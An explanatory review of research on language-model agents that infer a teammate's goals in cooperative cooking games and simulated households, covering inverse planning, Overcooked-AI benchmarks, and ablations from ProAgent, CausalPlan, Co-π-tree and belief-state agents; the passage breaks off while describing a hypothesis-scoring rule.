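# Language-model agents that infer a collaborator's goals in cooperative games and household tasks

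## What does it mean for a language-model agent to infer a partner's goal?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a large language model a text description of a situation and carries out the action the model chooses. Goal inference means estimating what a partner in a shared task, either a person or another program, wants to achieve from the partner's actions, words or both. It is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Most of the experiments date from 2023 to 2026 and take place in cooking games and simulated households, where a researcher can script the partner, replay a scene with a different agent and count the meals completed.

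*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a kitchen scene. One soup has finished cooking, and a second pot still needs an onion. The layout lets the human's cook load pots faster and the program's cook deliver soup faster, so the best plan is for the human to turn around and get an onion while the program gets a dish. But the human is standing next to the dishes and is probably about to pick one up. A program that predicts its partner will follow the best plan also goes for a dish, so both cooks try to deliver the same soup and neither brings the onion.

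A partner's goal can remain unclear even when they make a request in words. Suppose a person has carried two dirty mugs from the table to the dishwasher and calls back, "Could you bring me that as well?" A third dirty mug, a vase and a newspaper remain on the table. The request could mean any of the three, and only the person's earlier actions make the mug the likely one. HandMeThat, a benchmark of ambiguous household requests, uses puzzles of roughly this kind.

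### How the agent works

The language model's only input is text. A program converts the state of the kitchen game, an array of numbers, into sentences that give the position of each pot and dispenser, what each cook holds and how full the pots are. *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early agent of this type, used sentences such as "Player 0 holds one onion." The text also contains the rules and a list of permitted skills, which are named actions lasting several steps, such as filling a pot.

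The model replies with a short analysis of the scene and the name of one skill. The program may then check whether the skill is possible and, if it isn't, return the error to the model. For example, a cook with empty hands cannot put an onion in a pot. Next, a controller, usually an ordinary path-finding routine with no language model in it, turns the skill into single moves. When the skill ends, the program describes the new state and the loop starts again.

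The model in this loop needs no training in the particular kitchen or with the particular partner, which is much of its appeal, but all its information about the partner has to come as text. A description that lists only where the cooks stand and what they hold leaves out which way the partner has been walking, which may be the best clue to the partner's goal. To include it, the designer has to add a record of past states. If the program calls the model only when a skill ends, the agent can't respond to a partner's change of course until then.

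### What there is to infer

Papers use the word "intention" for predictions of quite different scope. The narrowest is the partner's next action, a single move on the grid, which matters because players can collide. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) uses a version of the cooking game in which two players who head for the same square both fail to move. Its interface draws the program's predicted next moves as arrows on the human player's screen.

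Guessing the partner's current skill is a larger inference, and in cooking games it determines who should do what. If the partner is fetching a dish, the agent can load a pot. Guessing the partner's final goal is a larger inference still. *Resonating Minds* (Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp, 2021) models the two separately. A cook's goal is the order it is working on, such as a tomato soup, and its intention is the item it is about to pick up. One skill can serve many goals, since every soup needs a plate.

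In the simplest cooking games, both players know from the start that they are making onion soup, so "goal inference" only means guessing a skill. When the menu has more recipes, the partner's final goal can also be uncertain. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The trained agent working with that person ignores this pattern and adds onions to the pot, producing a mixed soup that matches no order and earns nothing. Correctly predicting each of the person's movements would not have prevented this, because the agent needed to know which soup the person intended to make.

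An agent may also need to infer what its partner wants it to do. A cook who leaves an onion on a counter between two work areas may be offering it to the other cook or may just be freeing a hand. An agent can describe the action correctly and still fail to recognize an offer. In the example of the mug on the table, what the person wants the agent to do is the only question, and the person's actions are evidence about what the request means.

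An agent can treat its partner in three broad ways. It can ignore the partner's goal, choose whatever task looks best for itself and avoid the partner as it would a moving obstacle. It can follow instructions literally, without using evidence about the speaker's wider goal. Or it can infer the goal and act on that estimate. If a person says "bring me that as well", the first agent carries on with its own chore, the second brings any object that fits the words, and the third brings the dirty mug the person meant. In a kitchen where nobody speaks, there are no instructions to follow, so experiments there can only compare ignoring the partner with inferring its goal. Inference can also make an agent perform worse. If it wrongly concludes that its partner is taking care of the onions, it will leave a pot unfilled that it would otherwise have filled.

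### Inverse planning, with numbers

Planning runs from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way: it infers a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. The usual tool is Bayes' rule,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

where the last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the evidence is in. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

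Suppose a teammate is equally likely to want to fill the pot, which is to the left, or fetch a dish, which is to the right. A cook steps left with probability 0.8 when going to fill the pot and 0.2 when going to fetch a dish, perhaps to get out of someone's way. If the teammate steps left, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the pot and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the dish, so the posterior probability of the pot is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. After a second step left, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and the posterior rises to 0.32 / 0.34, or about 0.94. If the second step had gone right instead, the two steps would have cancelled out and the goals would again be equally likely.

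Watching the teammate doesn't help while their steps would be the same for either goal. If the dishes were directly behind the pot, for example, a step left would be equally likely under both goals, so the posterior would stay at 0.5 until the teammate walked past the pot.

The agent can then use the posterior to predict its partner's next move by averaging over the possible goals. After one step left, the probability that the next step is also left is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So the agent can be fairly sure of its partner's goal but less sure of the partner's next move.

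The figures 0.8 and 0.2 come from a model of how well people plan. A person is commonly assumed to choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). An action has a higher value if it leaves less effort to reach the goal, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If each remaining step lowers the value by 1 and the teammate can only go left or right, a step the right way leaves a route two steps shorter than a step the wrong way, so the odds of stepping the right way are exp(2β) to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a β of about 0.69. At β = 2, a single step would put the posterior at 0.98. At β = 0, the teammate wanders at random and its movements carry no information. An observer who sets β too high will therefore become overconfident about the goal of a partner who moves indecisively.

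*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed this scheme as an account of how people explain what others do. Their fuller study, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), tested it. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze towards one of three marked letters and, whenever the film paused, rated how likely each letter was to be the target. The version of the model that best matched their ratings allowed the goal to change along the way, so older evidence counted for less. That feature also suits kitchens, where a cook moves on to something new every few seconds.

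*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turns the account of how an observer infers goals into a method for teammates, called Bayesian Delegation. Each cook assigns a probability to every way of dividing the sub-tasks among the cooks, including divisions that put two cooks on the same sub-task. Sub-tasks that cannot begin yet get probability zero, and quick ones start with higher probabilities. Each cook updates the probabilities after every move it observes, then acts on the most probable division.

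Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of agents using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 steps on average. Pairs of "greedy" agents, which chose whatever they could complete fastest and ignored the other cook, averaged 71.1. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of inference, because the greedy agents also couldn't represent shared tasks, and one of the kitchens requires passing things across a counter. A better comparison is with agents that started from the same prior but never updated it. They averaged 37.6 steps with two cooks and 41.3 with three, while Bayesian Delegation averaged 35.3 and 34.5. With two cooks, then, most of the benefit came from a sensible prior about who should do what, and watching the partner added a little.

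Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, tested a similar agent with 111 human participants. The agent inferred its partner's sub-task, and if the partner wanted the same one and was closer to it, the agent switched to another. Teams of a person and this agent scored about 122 points more per game than teams of a person and an otherwise identical planner that ignored intentions. That is a bit less than the 150 points earned by serving one dish the moment its order appeared. The gain was largest on maps with long walks between stations, where pursuing a sub-task that someone else has already taken wastes the most time.

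Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because the planner must repeatedly work out sensible behaviour under every candidate goal. Pöppel and colleagues judged the full method too slow for real-time play. A typical language-model agent instead reads the description and writes a sentence such as "the other player is probably going for a dish", drawing on what it learned about cooks and kitchens from its training text. Nobody has to list the goals or specify a β. But the sentence usually comes without a posterior, so "probably" might mean a probability of 0.6 or 0.95.

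### Overcooked-AI and its usual partners

The cooking game in most of these experiments is Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues built in 2019 as a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch, which earns the team 20 points. At each time step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever it is facing. A game often lasts 400 steps. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the only thing hidden from each is what the other intends to do.

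The scores in the table come from *OvercookedV2*, in which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on each of the five standard layouts. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself, and in cross-play, it plays with one of the other nine.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after training from varied starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
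| Cramped Room | The cooks collide easily | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must circulate without blocking each other | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

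Researchers mostly study zero-shot coordination, which is working with a partner the agent has never met. They draw that partner from a few standard types. One type is the self-play agent, which learned the game with copies of itself and tends to be rigid. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues saw such agents wait at the top pot for a soup while the human filled the bottom one, which the agents had never learned to use.

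Population-trained agents practised with a variety of partners. In the best-known method, Fictitious Co-Play, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many self-play agents and with earlier, less skilled snapshots of them. This agent scored higher with new human partners than self-play agents did. Later methods look for more variety. According to *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), MEP rewards diversity in the population directly, and CoMeDi seeks out partners that score badly with one another.

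A human proxy is a model trained to imitate recorded human play and used in place of a person. Each of the original proxies learned from half of the 12 to 17 games recorded for its layout. The proxies sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in one place. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they played well below the human average. Unlike people, they also do not learn during a game. When Carroll and colleagues repeated their comparison with 60 recruits in place of the proxies, agents trained with a model of human play still outperformed self-play agents overall, but by a smaller margin. They guessed that people had learned how to work with the rigid self-play agents. Researchers still use proxies. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests its agents with both a behaviour-cloned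 proxy and real people.

### Why the team's score is weak evidence

In four of the five layouts, one cook can make and serve soup without help. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that a team can therefore score well while one member idles or works alone, and that a person will often make up for a partner who does not adapt. They instead counted handovers, in which one cook's action makes possible a later action by the other, such as leaving an onion that the other picks up. A handover counted only if the object ended up in a served soup and did not just go back and forth. Leading trained agents produced few handovers even in teams with high scores, which shows how little the score alone can establish. The count can also miss coordination, since two cooks who read each other perfectly and each take a pot would register no handovers.

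Even in Forced Coordination, where both cooks must contribute, a cook can play its part without estimating the other's intentions, because the walls largely determine who does what. Path-finding can also be mistaken for understanding. When a controller steers around a partner standing in the way, the agent looks considerate, but the language model may have had no part in it.

A low score is also hard to interpret. In the table, the Counter Circuit score falls from 163 to 59 in cross-play, mostly because strangers create situations the agents haven't seen before. When Gessler and colleagues retrained the agents from a wide range of starting positions, still never with a different partner, the cross-play score rose to 140. They conclude that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. That may go slightly too far, since gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter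 Circuit remained after the retraining.

A more informative test is to keep the kitchen fixed, change the partner and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *PopGen* (2026) includes such a test with scripted partners. One partner fetches dishes and serves soup but never touches an onion, so a sensible teammate would load the pots. With this partner, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot and did almost nothing else. With a partner that only loaded onions, the same agent picked up a dish about 22 times a game but never filled it. The paper's own agent put about five onions a game in the pot with the partner that served, and almost none with the partners that loaded onions.

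If a language-model agent writes down its guess about its partner before acting, a researcher can also compare the guess with what the partner does next, and the agent's chosen skill with the guess. These comparisons help show whether the agent misread its partner or read the partner correctly but responded poorly, which can't be determined from the number of soups served. However, the written guess may not be what drove the agent's choice.

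## How does an agent guess a teammate's intention in a cooking game, and does the guess help?

ProAgent has the language model write its guess about the teammate's intention on a separate line before it chooses its own skill, so researchers can remove that line and see whether the score changes. Zhang and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and did not train it on the game. That model is now several generations old, so its absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons between versions of the agent are more useful because they give some idea of how much the guess contributed.

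### One decision, step by step

Before play starts, the program gives the model a prompt containing the aim of the game, its rules and some worked examples. The rules list six main skills: picking up an onion, putting it in a pot, picking up a dish, filling the dish with soup, delivering the soup, and putting an object down on a counter. The prompt also includes a statement that the players can't communicate and an instruction to ignore information about locations.

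The paper includes the log of one decision, at time step 38 of a game. The agent, Player 0, holds a dish, Player 1 holds an onion, and the pot contains a finished soup. The program describes this scene in sentences and adds the latest entries from a memory of past scenes and the model's analyses, guesses and chosen skills. The memory has a fixed length, so new entries replace the oldest.

The model first analyzes the scene in ordinary prose. It then predicts Player 1's intention, which it must express as one skill from the list, in this case putting the onion in the pot. After that, it chooses its own skill, which is to fill the dish with soup. This choice fits the prediction well because the pot is full, and Player 1 can't add the onion until somebody takes the soup out.

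Next, the program checks the skill's preconditions. Filling a dish requires a dish in hand and a soup that is cooking or ready, so this choice passes. If a skill fails, the program asks the model to go through the preconditions one at a time and then double-check its answer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had chosen to pick up an onion while holding a dish. The model first reported that its hand was empty and corrected this only at the double-check. The program then puts the explanation into a new prompt, and the model writes a new guess about the teammate and a new plan. When Zhang and colleagues removed the checking loop, the agent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. Most of that loss probably had little to do with the teammate, since an agent holding a dish can't pick up an onion whoever it is working with.

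A search routine then handles the movement. In the logged example, the agent steps up to the pot, interacts with it, and has the soup by time step 40. The pot is now empty, so Player 1 can load it.

The last step is belief correction. The program compares the model's guess with what the teammate did, and it can correct a mistake in two ways. Suppose Player 1 had put the onion down on a counter. The program could replace the wrong guess in the memory with "place object on counter", or it could keep the guess and add a note that it was wrong. Replacement gives the model an accurate history of the teammate's actions, but it erases the fact that the teammate did something unexpected. The note preserves that fact, and the model may be able to infer from it what caused the error. Either form of correction can only help with later decisions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the guesses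 were right, a score for belief correction on its own, or a comparison of the two forms.

### What the guess rests on

In one of the prompt's worked examples, Player 1 has empty hands and neither pot is full. The analysis reads "he should pick up an onion", and the next line lists picking up an onion as Player 1's intention. The example uses what a sensible cook should do as a prediction of what this cook will do. In Bayesian terms, that is closer to a prior than to an update on the teammate's behaviour.

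The instruction to ignore locations has the same effect, because the agent can't use where the teammate is heading as a clue. It has to guess from what the teammate is holding, the state of the pots and the record of recent skills. These are often enough. For example, a cook holding an onion can do little except put it in a pot or set it down. When the teammate is empty-handed, the guess depends mostly on what needs doing in the kitchen.

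One would therefore expect ProAgent to do well with teammates who play sensibly and badly with teammates who have learned odd routines.

### Scores with trained partners and human proxies

Zhang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five agents trained by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), MEP, population-based training (PBT) and COLE, a 2023 method for cooperating with unfamiliar partners. They paired all six algorithms with one another on the five standard layouts, ran ten games for each pair and then swapped the starting positions. The table gives each algorithm's average over its five partners.

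| Layout | Agent's position | ProAgent | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Player 0 | 197 | 196 (FCP) |
| Cramped Room | Player 1 | 194 | 196 (FCP) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Player 0 | 229 | 201 (COLE) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Player 1 | 230 | 184 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | Player 0 | 175 | 169 (COLE) |
| Coordination Ring | Player 1 | 183 | 159 (MEP) |
| Forced Coordination | Player 0 | 50 | 45 (FCP) |
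| Forced Coordination | Player 1 | 31 | 62 (PBT) |
| Counter Circuit | Player 0 | 126 | 96 (COLE) |
| Counter Circuit | Player 1 | 129 | 101 (COLE) |

ProAgent's clearest wins are in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. Its lead of about 31 points as Player 0 in Counter Circuit equals roughly one and a half soups a game. In Cramped Room, it only matched FCP. The paper reports a spread of about 30 points for ProAgent's scores in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, but labels it as standard error in one place and standard deviation in another. Either way, the 6-point lead as Player 0 in Coordination Ring is weak evidence that ProAgent plays better there.

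The averages also cover slightly different sets of partners, because no algorithm plays with itself. Only the trained agents' averages include games with ProAgent, which was a good partner in most layouts. This probably made ProAgent's lead look a little smaller than it was.

ProAgent did poorly as Player 1 in Forced Coordination, where it has the onions and dishes and must pass them across a row of counters to a partner who has the pots. It scored 31, half of PBT's 62. The paper describes this as a loss to PBT, but COLE (57), MEP (39) and FCP (32) also scored higher, so ProAgent came fifth out of six.

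Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to conventions that the trained agents had developed with their own copies. Two FCP agents always pass onions over the first counter and dishes over the third, whereas two COLE agents pass dishes over the first. An FCP partner also held back from putting onions in the pots when it played with ProAgent. Better reasoning about intentions might not have solved this, because the list of skills includes placing an object on a counter but doesn't specify which counter. If the partner only collects onions from one spot, ProAgent can't express that as a prediction or act on it deliberately.

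With five human proxies as partners, ProAgent beat the trained agents on four of the five layouts and improved on COLE by more than 10% on average. It did particularly well as Player 0 in Forced Coordination, where it handles the pots. Zhang and colleagues did not test ProAgent with human players.

ProAgent has a language model's general knowledge, a check for impossible actions and a ready-made path-finder that steers it around teammates who block the way. The trained agents have none of these, so guessing the teammate's intention may not be why ProAgent scores higher.

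### How much the guess added

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the guess helps by removing parts of the model's reply in Cramped Room. The full agent scored 204, and it scored 184 without the line about the teammate's intention. When they also removed the analysis, so that the model named a skill straight away, the score fell to 100.

Each soup scores 20 points, so guessing the teammate's intention added one soup a game. Having the model describe and think about the scene before it acted added a little over four, about 80% of the total gain. Such analysis tends to help language models on many kinds of problem, including ones with no teammate.

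Even the one-soup difference is uncertain, because the text doesn't include error bars for these scores, the number of games or which partners were used. Since every game's score is a multiple of 20, an average of exactly 204 requires at least five games. With five, the totals would be 51, 46 and 25 soups. The drop from 46 to 25 is unlikely to be luck, but the drop from 51 to 46 could easily shrink or grow in another five games.

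The experiment may also understate the value of reasoning about the teammate because it used Cramped Room. Gessler and colleagues found that trained agents do almost as well there with strangers as with copies of themselves, so knowing a partner's habits helps them little. A test in Counter Circuit, where they do much worse with strangers, would have been more informative.

The analysis also contains some reasoning about the teammate. In the example above, it includes a sentence about what Player 1 should do, and the intention line only restates that as a skill. Removing the line may therefore have left much of the inference in place. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that states the teammate's intention without any analysis, which would have helped to separate their effects. The safest reading is that stating the teammate's intention explicitly added little in an easy kitchen when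 the model had already written about the scene.

### Smaller models and the problem of impossible actions

The choice of language model made a bigger difference. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPlan*, put smaller open models into the ProAgent framework. With Llama-8B, a model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, ProAgent averaged 111 in Cramped Room as Player 1. With GPT-3.5 and the same five kinds of trained partner, it had scored 194 in that position. The gap of about 83 points is four times what the intention line was worth in the ablation. (Nguyen and colleagues describe ProAgent's published scores as GPT-4 results, but ProAgent's own appendix gives GPT-3.5.)

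Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to impossible actions, such as putting an onion in a pot before picking one up. Their method, CausalPlan, reduces these errors with a table of scores learned from recorded play. A trained agent first plays the game, and the program turns each moment into a list of yes-or-no facts, including what each cook holds. The program then fits a model that predicts the agent's next skill from those facts and its previous skill. The resulting table scores how strongly each fact or previous skill is linked to each next skill. In Cramped Room, for example, the link between a pot with two onions and adding another onion scores 0.9, while the link between picking up an onion and then filling a dish with soup scores 0.

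During play, the language model proposes several skills, each with a probability. CausalPlan adds up the table's links for each proposal and combines the two numbers:

combined score = γ × model's probability + (1 − γ) × table's score

The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the model's preference gets. The softmax formula then turns the combined scores into probabilities, and the program picks a skill at random using those probabilities. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to picking up a dish and 0.4 to picking up an onion, the table gives them 0.2 and 0.9, and γ is 0.5. The combined scores are 0.40 and 0.65, so the softmax makes the onion more likely, at about 56%. If the model proposes no legal skill, the program takes the one with the highest score in the table.

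With Llama-8B in Cramped Room, CausalPlan averaged 151 to ProAgent's 111, a gain of 40 points, or two soups. About 10 of those points came from splitting the prompt into separate requests for an analysis and a plan, 20 from reweighting the model's proposals, and about 9 from the fallback for impossible proposals. The results varied a lot. ProAgent averaged 67 with the PBT partner, with a standard deviation of 63 across three runs, and it beat CausalPlan 180 to 160 with the FCP partner. With the much larger Llama-70B, the reported gain across all layouts was about 22%.

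CausalPlan adapts somewhat to the teammate without predicting what they will do. If the other cook already has a filled dish, the table can favour a different task. The sample prompts contain no separate line for the teammate's intention. So its two extra soups are mostly evidence that small models benefit from help with the rules and the order of tasks. The word "causal" may be too strong, because the table records which skills a competent player tends to choose in which circumstances, and some of the gain may come from imitating that player.

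### Making the prediction before the game

An agent that consults a language model at every decision is slow. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) have the model do its reasoning before the game. Their method, Co-π-tree, uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write two decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules. One predicts the teammate's current skill, and the other chooses the agent's own. GPT-4o then converts both trees into a Python program, which plays without calling the model again.

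The program revises its first draft over ten rounds. In each round, it plays trial games with a practice partner, and GPT-4o reads a record of the games that includes the wrong predictions about the teammate. GPT-4o picks out one rule that seems to be losing points and suggests a change. The planner then writes new trees, and the program keeps them only if they score at least as well as the best so far. The final tests use different agents from the practice partner.

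Most of the prediction rules are simple. If the teammate is still holding an onion they just picked up, the tree predicts that they will put it in a pot. If they have a dish, it predicts that they will fill it. The first draft always predicted that an empty-handed teammate would go for an onion. A later version predicts that they will go for a dish if a soup is ready and no pot needs onions.

In the example that Zhang, Liang and colleagues print, from Cramped Room with a human proxy as the practice partner, the revisions raised the score from 160 to 187. Two of the three changes they describe concerned the agent's own handling of dishes, and only one concerned the prediction. The finished tree also shows how rarely the prediction matters. Read from the top, its rules use the guess about the teammate in a single situation: the agent has empty hands, a soup is ready and no pot needs onions.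 If the latest guess is that the teammate is getting or filling a dish, the agent picks up an onion for the next soup. Otherwise it gets the dish itself. In every other case, the agent's own hands and the state of the pots settle what it does. (One rule tells an agent with a dish in its hands to pick up an onion, which is impossible. At least a reader can see the mistake, which would be very hard in a neural network.)

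The study includes two ablations that together come closer than ProAgent's to isolating the value of inference. In one, GPT-4o writes both trees, but the action tree does not use the prediction during play. In the other, GPT-4o writes no prediction tree, and the action tree does not depend on the teammate's behaviour. The table shows the scores with trained partners and human proxies, averaged over the two starting positions.

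| Layout | No prediction | Prediction written, not used | Prediction used (full method) | ProAgent | CausalPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 167 | 176 | 181 | 170 | 172 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251 | 262 | 257 | 243 | 240 |
| Coordination Ring | 155 | 169 | 164 | 147 | 154 |
| Forced Coordination | 47 | 55 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| Counter Circuit | 106 | 112 | 117 | 107 | 107 |
| Average | 145 | 155 | 154 | 142 | 144 |

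The full method averaged about 9 points more than the version with no prediction, or less than half a soup per game. It scored higher in all ten combinations of layout and position, so the effect is probably real, even though individual scores had standard deviations of roughly 15 to 35 points. But the version that made a prediction and then ignored it did just as well. It beat the full method in six of the ten combinations, including both positions in Coordination Ring, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination.

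Writing rules about the teammate seems to have helped GPT-4o write better rules for the agent, but looking at the prediction during the game seems to have added nothing on average. This fits ProAgent's ablation, in which most of the benefit came from thinking before acting. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that predictions may be less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret, as trained agents' actions often are.

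The comparison with ProAgent and CausalPlan supports the same conclusion. The paper's headline figure is a 35.4% improvement over the average of all the other methods, some of which are weak. The improvement is about 8%, or half a soup, over ProAgent and about 6% over CausalPlan. The tree without prediction scored slightly higher on average than ProAgent, which predicts its teammate's behaviour at every decision. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tree had practised on the layout and ProAgent had not. Without the ten rounds of revision, the full method averaged 142, the same as ProAgent, so the gain from practice was about as large as the method's whole advantage over ProAgent.

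These agents all still did poorly as Player 1 in Forced Coordination, where the full tree scored 36, CausalPlan 35 and ProAgent 33. PBT again led with 61. Zhang, Liang and colleagues think the tree scores low because it learns its practice partner's habits for passing objects and is then paired with a partner who has different ones.

The clearest advantage of the trees is speed. Compared with the average of ProAgent and CausalPlan, Co-π-tree made 77.7% fewer calls to a language model over a complete run and took 97.1% less time per decision. Its ten rounds of four calls each come to about 40 calls, plus any needed to repair faulty code, and later games need none. But when the researchers moved agents to a new kitchen layout without further training, ProAgent kept more of its performance than the tree did, because it reasons afresh about each scene.

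The result was different with real people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, nearly all new to the game, assigned them to layouts and had each play two games with every version of the tree. The full method had the highest average on all five layouts, followed by the version that made a prediction but did not use it, and then the version that made no prediction. The sample is small, but the reversal makes sense if the prediction rules describe a sensible cook fairly well and people behave more like one than the trained agents do. ProAgent was not included in these games because it replied too slowly for a person to play with it in real time.

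## How is a partner's mind written into the prompt?

ProAgent keeps its written guesses about its teammate only briefly. Other agents keep text about the partner or the shared task for longer, and the program puts it back into the prompt whenever the language model has to choose. Experiments have used three formats: a belief state, which lists what the agent takes to be true; a set of competing hypotheses about the partner's strategy; and nested beliefs, which include what the partner believes about the agent. Because each format gives the language model more notes, a higher score could come from a better model of the partner or just from better record-keeping.

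### Belief states

Suppose an agent shares a kitchen with a cook called Sam and can see only part of the room. An invented belief state for it might read:

> Step 140. Pot 1: two onions. Pot 2: unknown, last seen empty at step 90. Clean dishes: unknown. Sam: last seen by the dish rack, holding a dish.

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) tested a text of this kind in a bomb-disposal game. Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, search five rooms for five bombs. Defusing a bomb takes one to three cuts in the right order of colours, and each agent has wire cutters for only two of the three colours. In each round an agent can move to a neighbouring room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and can also message both teammates. It sees the contents of its own room and where its teammates are, but learns what they did only if they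 tell it. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points per cut, up to 90.

Li and colleagues found two recurring failures. First, agents lost track of details in a long prompt. They tried to walk between rooms with no hallway between them, or to use cutters they didn't have, although the prompt contained the map and the list of tools. Second, agents formed false beliefs about the game's state. An agent might search for a bomb that the team had already defused, or announce a bomb's colour sequence without having inspected it. The prompt made this second failure likely because it held only the rules and the last two rounds. An agent that inspected a bomb in round 5 had no record of the result by round 9 unless somebody had repeated it.

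The belief state was meant to fix both problems. The program gives each agent a filled-in example with headings for its role, the round, the score, what it can see, its teammates' locations, the map, the five bombs, everyone's tools and the allowed actions. Anything the agent hasn't learned is marked "unknown". After each observation, the model rewrites the text and the program keeps the new version in the prompt. For example, when Alpha inspects bomb 1, it changes the bomb's sequence from "unknown" to "red". The prompt contains no rules for making these updates.

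| Team | Score out of 90 | Rounds needed | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | Ran out of time at 30 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| MAPPO, trained by reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner with shared information | 90 | 6.0 | – |

The two language models date from March 2023, and each team played only three games. Even so, a gap of 16 rounds is far too large to put down to luck, since the standard deviations were between 2 and 3 rounds. The belief state brought GPT-4 close to MAPPO, which had practised for 45 million time steps. (Li and colleagues describe four conditions, but their results leave out GPT-3.5 with a belief state, so it isn't clear whether a weaker model could have kept the notes accurately.)

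The drop in invalid actions explains only part of the improvement. If each agent made one attempt per round, the GPT-4 team needed about 61 valid actions without the belief state and 32 with it. The agents must also have wasted fewer valid actions, such as trips to look for bombs that no longer needed defusing.

The belief state in Li and colleagues' paper records the agent's own knowledge of the game. The only information it includes about teammates is their locations and tools, which the game supplies. It doesn't include what they know, believe or plan to do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the teammates' knowledge, which might also help an agent decide when a message is worth sending.

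"Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models" tested whether agents could work out what their teammates knew by asking them questions after they acted, such as whether Charlie knew the contents of Room 5. Human annotators judged the answers. With a belief state in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% on questions about its own knowledge, from 60% to 80% on what a teammate knew, and from 64% to 69% on what a teammate knew about the agent's knowledge. An agent with a good record of events can more easily work out who has seen what, but the improvement was smallest on the last type of question, which required the most reasoning about another mind.

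Better record-keeping is therefore the most likely explanation for the faster games. Newer models accept longer prompts, so one test could give the agent its full history without a belief state. Another could add a line about each teammate's knowledge and plans to the existing belief state and see whether the team gets faster. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports a similar ablation, though its agent is a trained network with no language model. Adding estimates of the partner's location and behaviour separately each improved coordination, and using both worked best.

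Written belief states can also help when an agent has only the world to track. The agent in *Agent-BRACE* (2026) uses one to follow, for instance, which ingredients it has chopped or burned and which facts it still has to look up in a cookbook. It succeeded in 79% of episodes on average across three kinds of text game. Without the training reward for accurate belief states, it succeeded in 75%, still more than every rival method in the main comparison.

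### Competing hypotheses

A belief state usually holds one version of the facts. An agent that is unsure what kind of cook Sam is can instead keep several descriptions and score them, as in this invented fragment:

The prompt can list hypotheses about the partner, each with a score and a predicted next action. For example, hypothesis A, with a score of 0.66, is that Sam only serves soup and never loads pots, so Sam will pick up a dish next. Hypothesis B, with a score of 0.36, is that Sam does whichever job is closest, so Sam will pick up an onion next.

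*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that works this way and runs on a late-2023 version of GPT-4. In its cooking game, the agent reviews its hypotheses each time a player delivers a dish. Ordinary code first labels what the teammate has done, such as picking up a tomato. GPT-4 reads these labels and the best earlier hypotheses, then writes a new or improved description of the teammate's strategy, specialism and competence. It makes a separate prediction of the teammate's next behaviour from each of up to five leading hypotheses and from the newest one. At the next delivery, another call to GPT-4 judges whether each prediction came true.

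The program updates each score with a simple rule from research on animal learning:

new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

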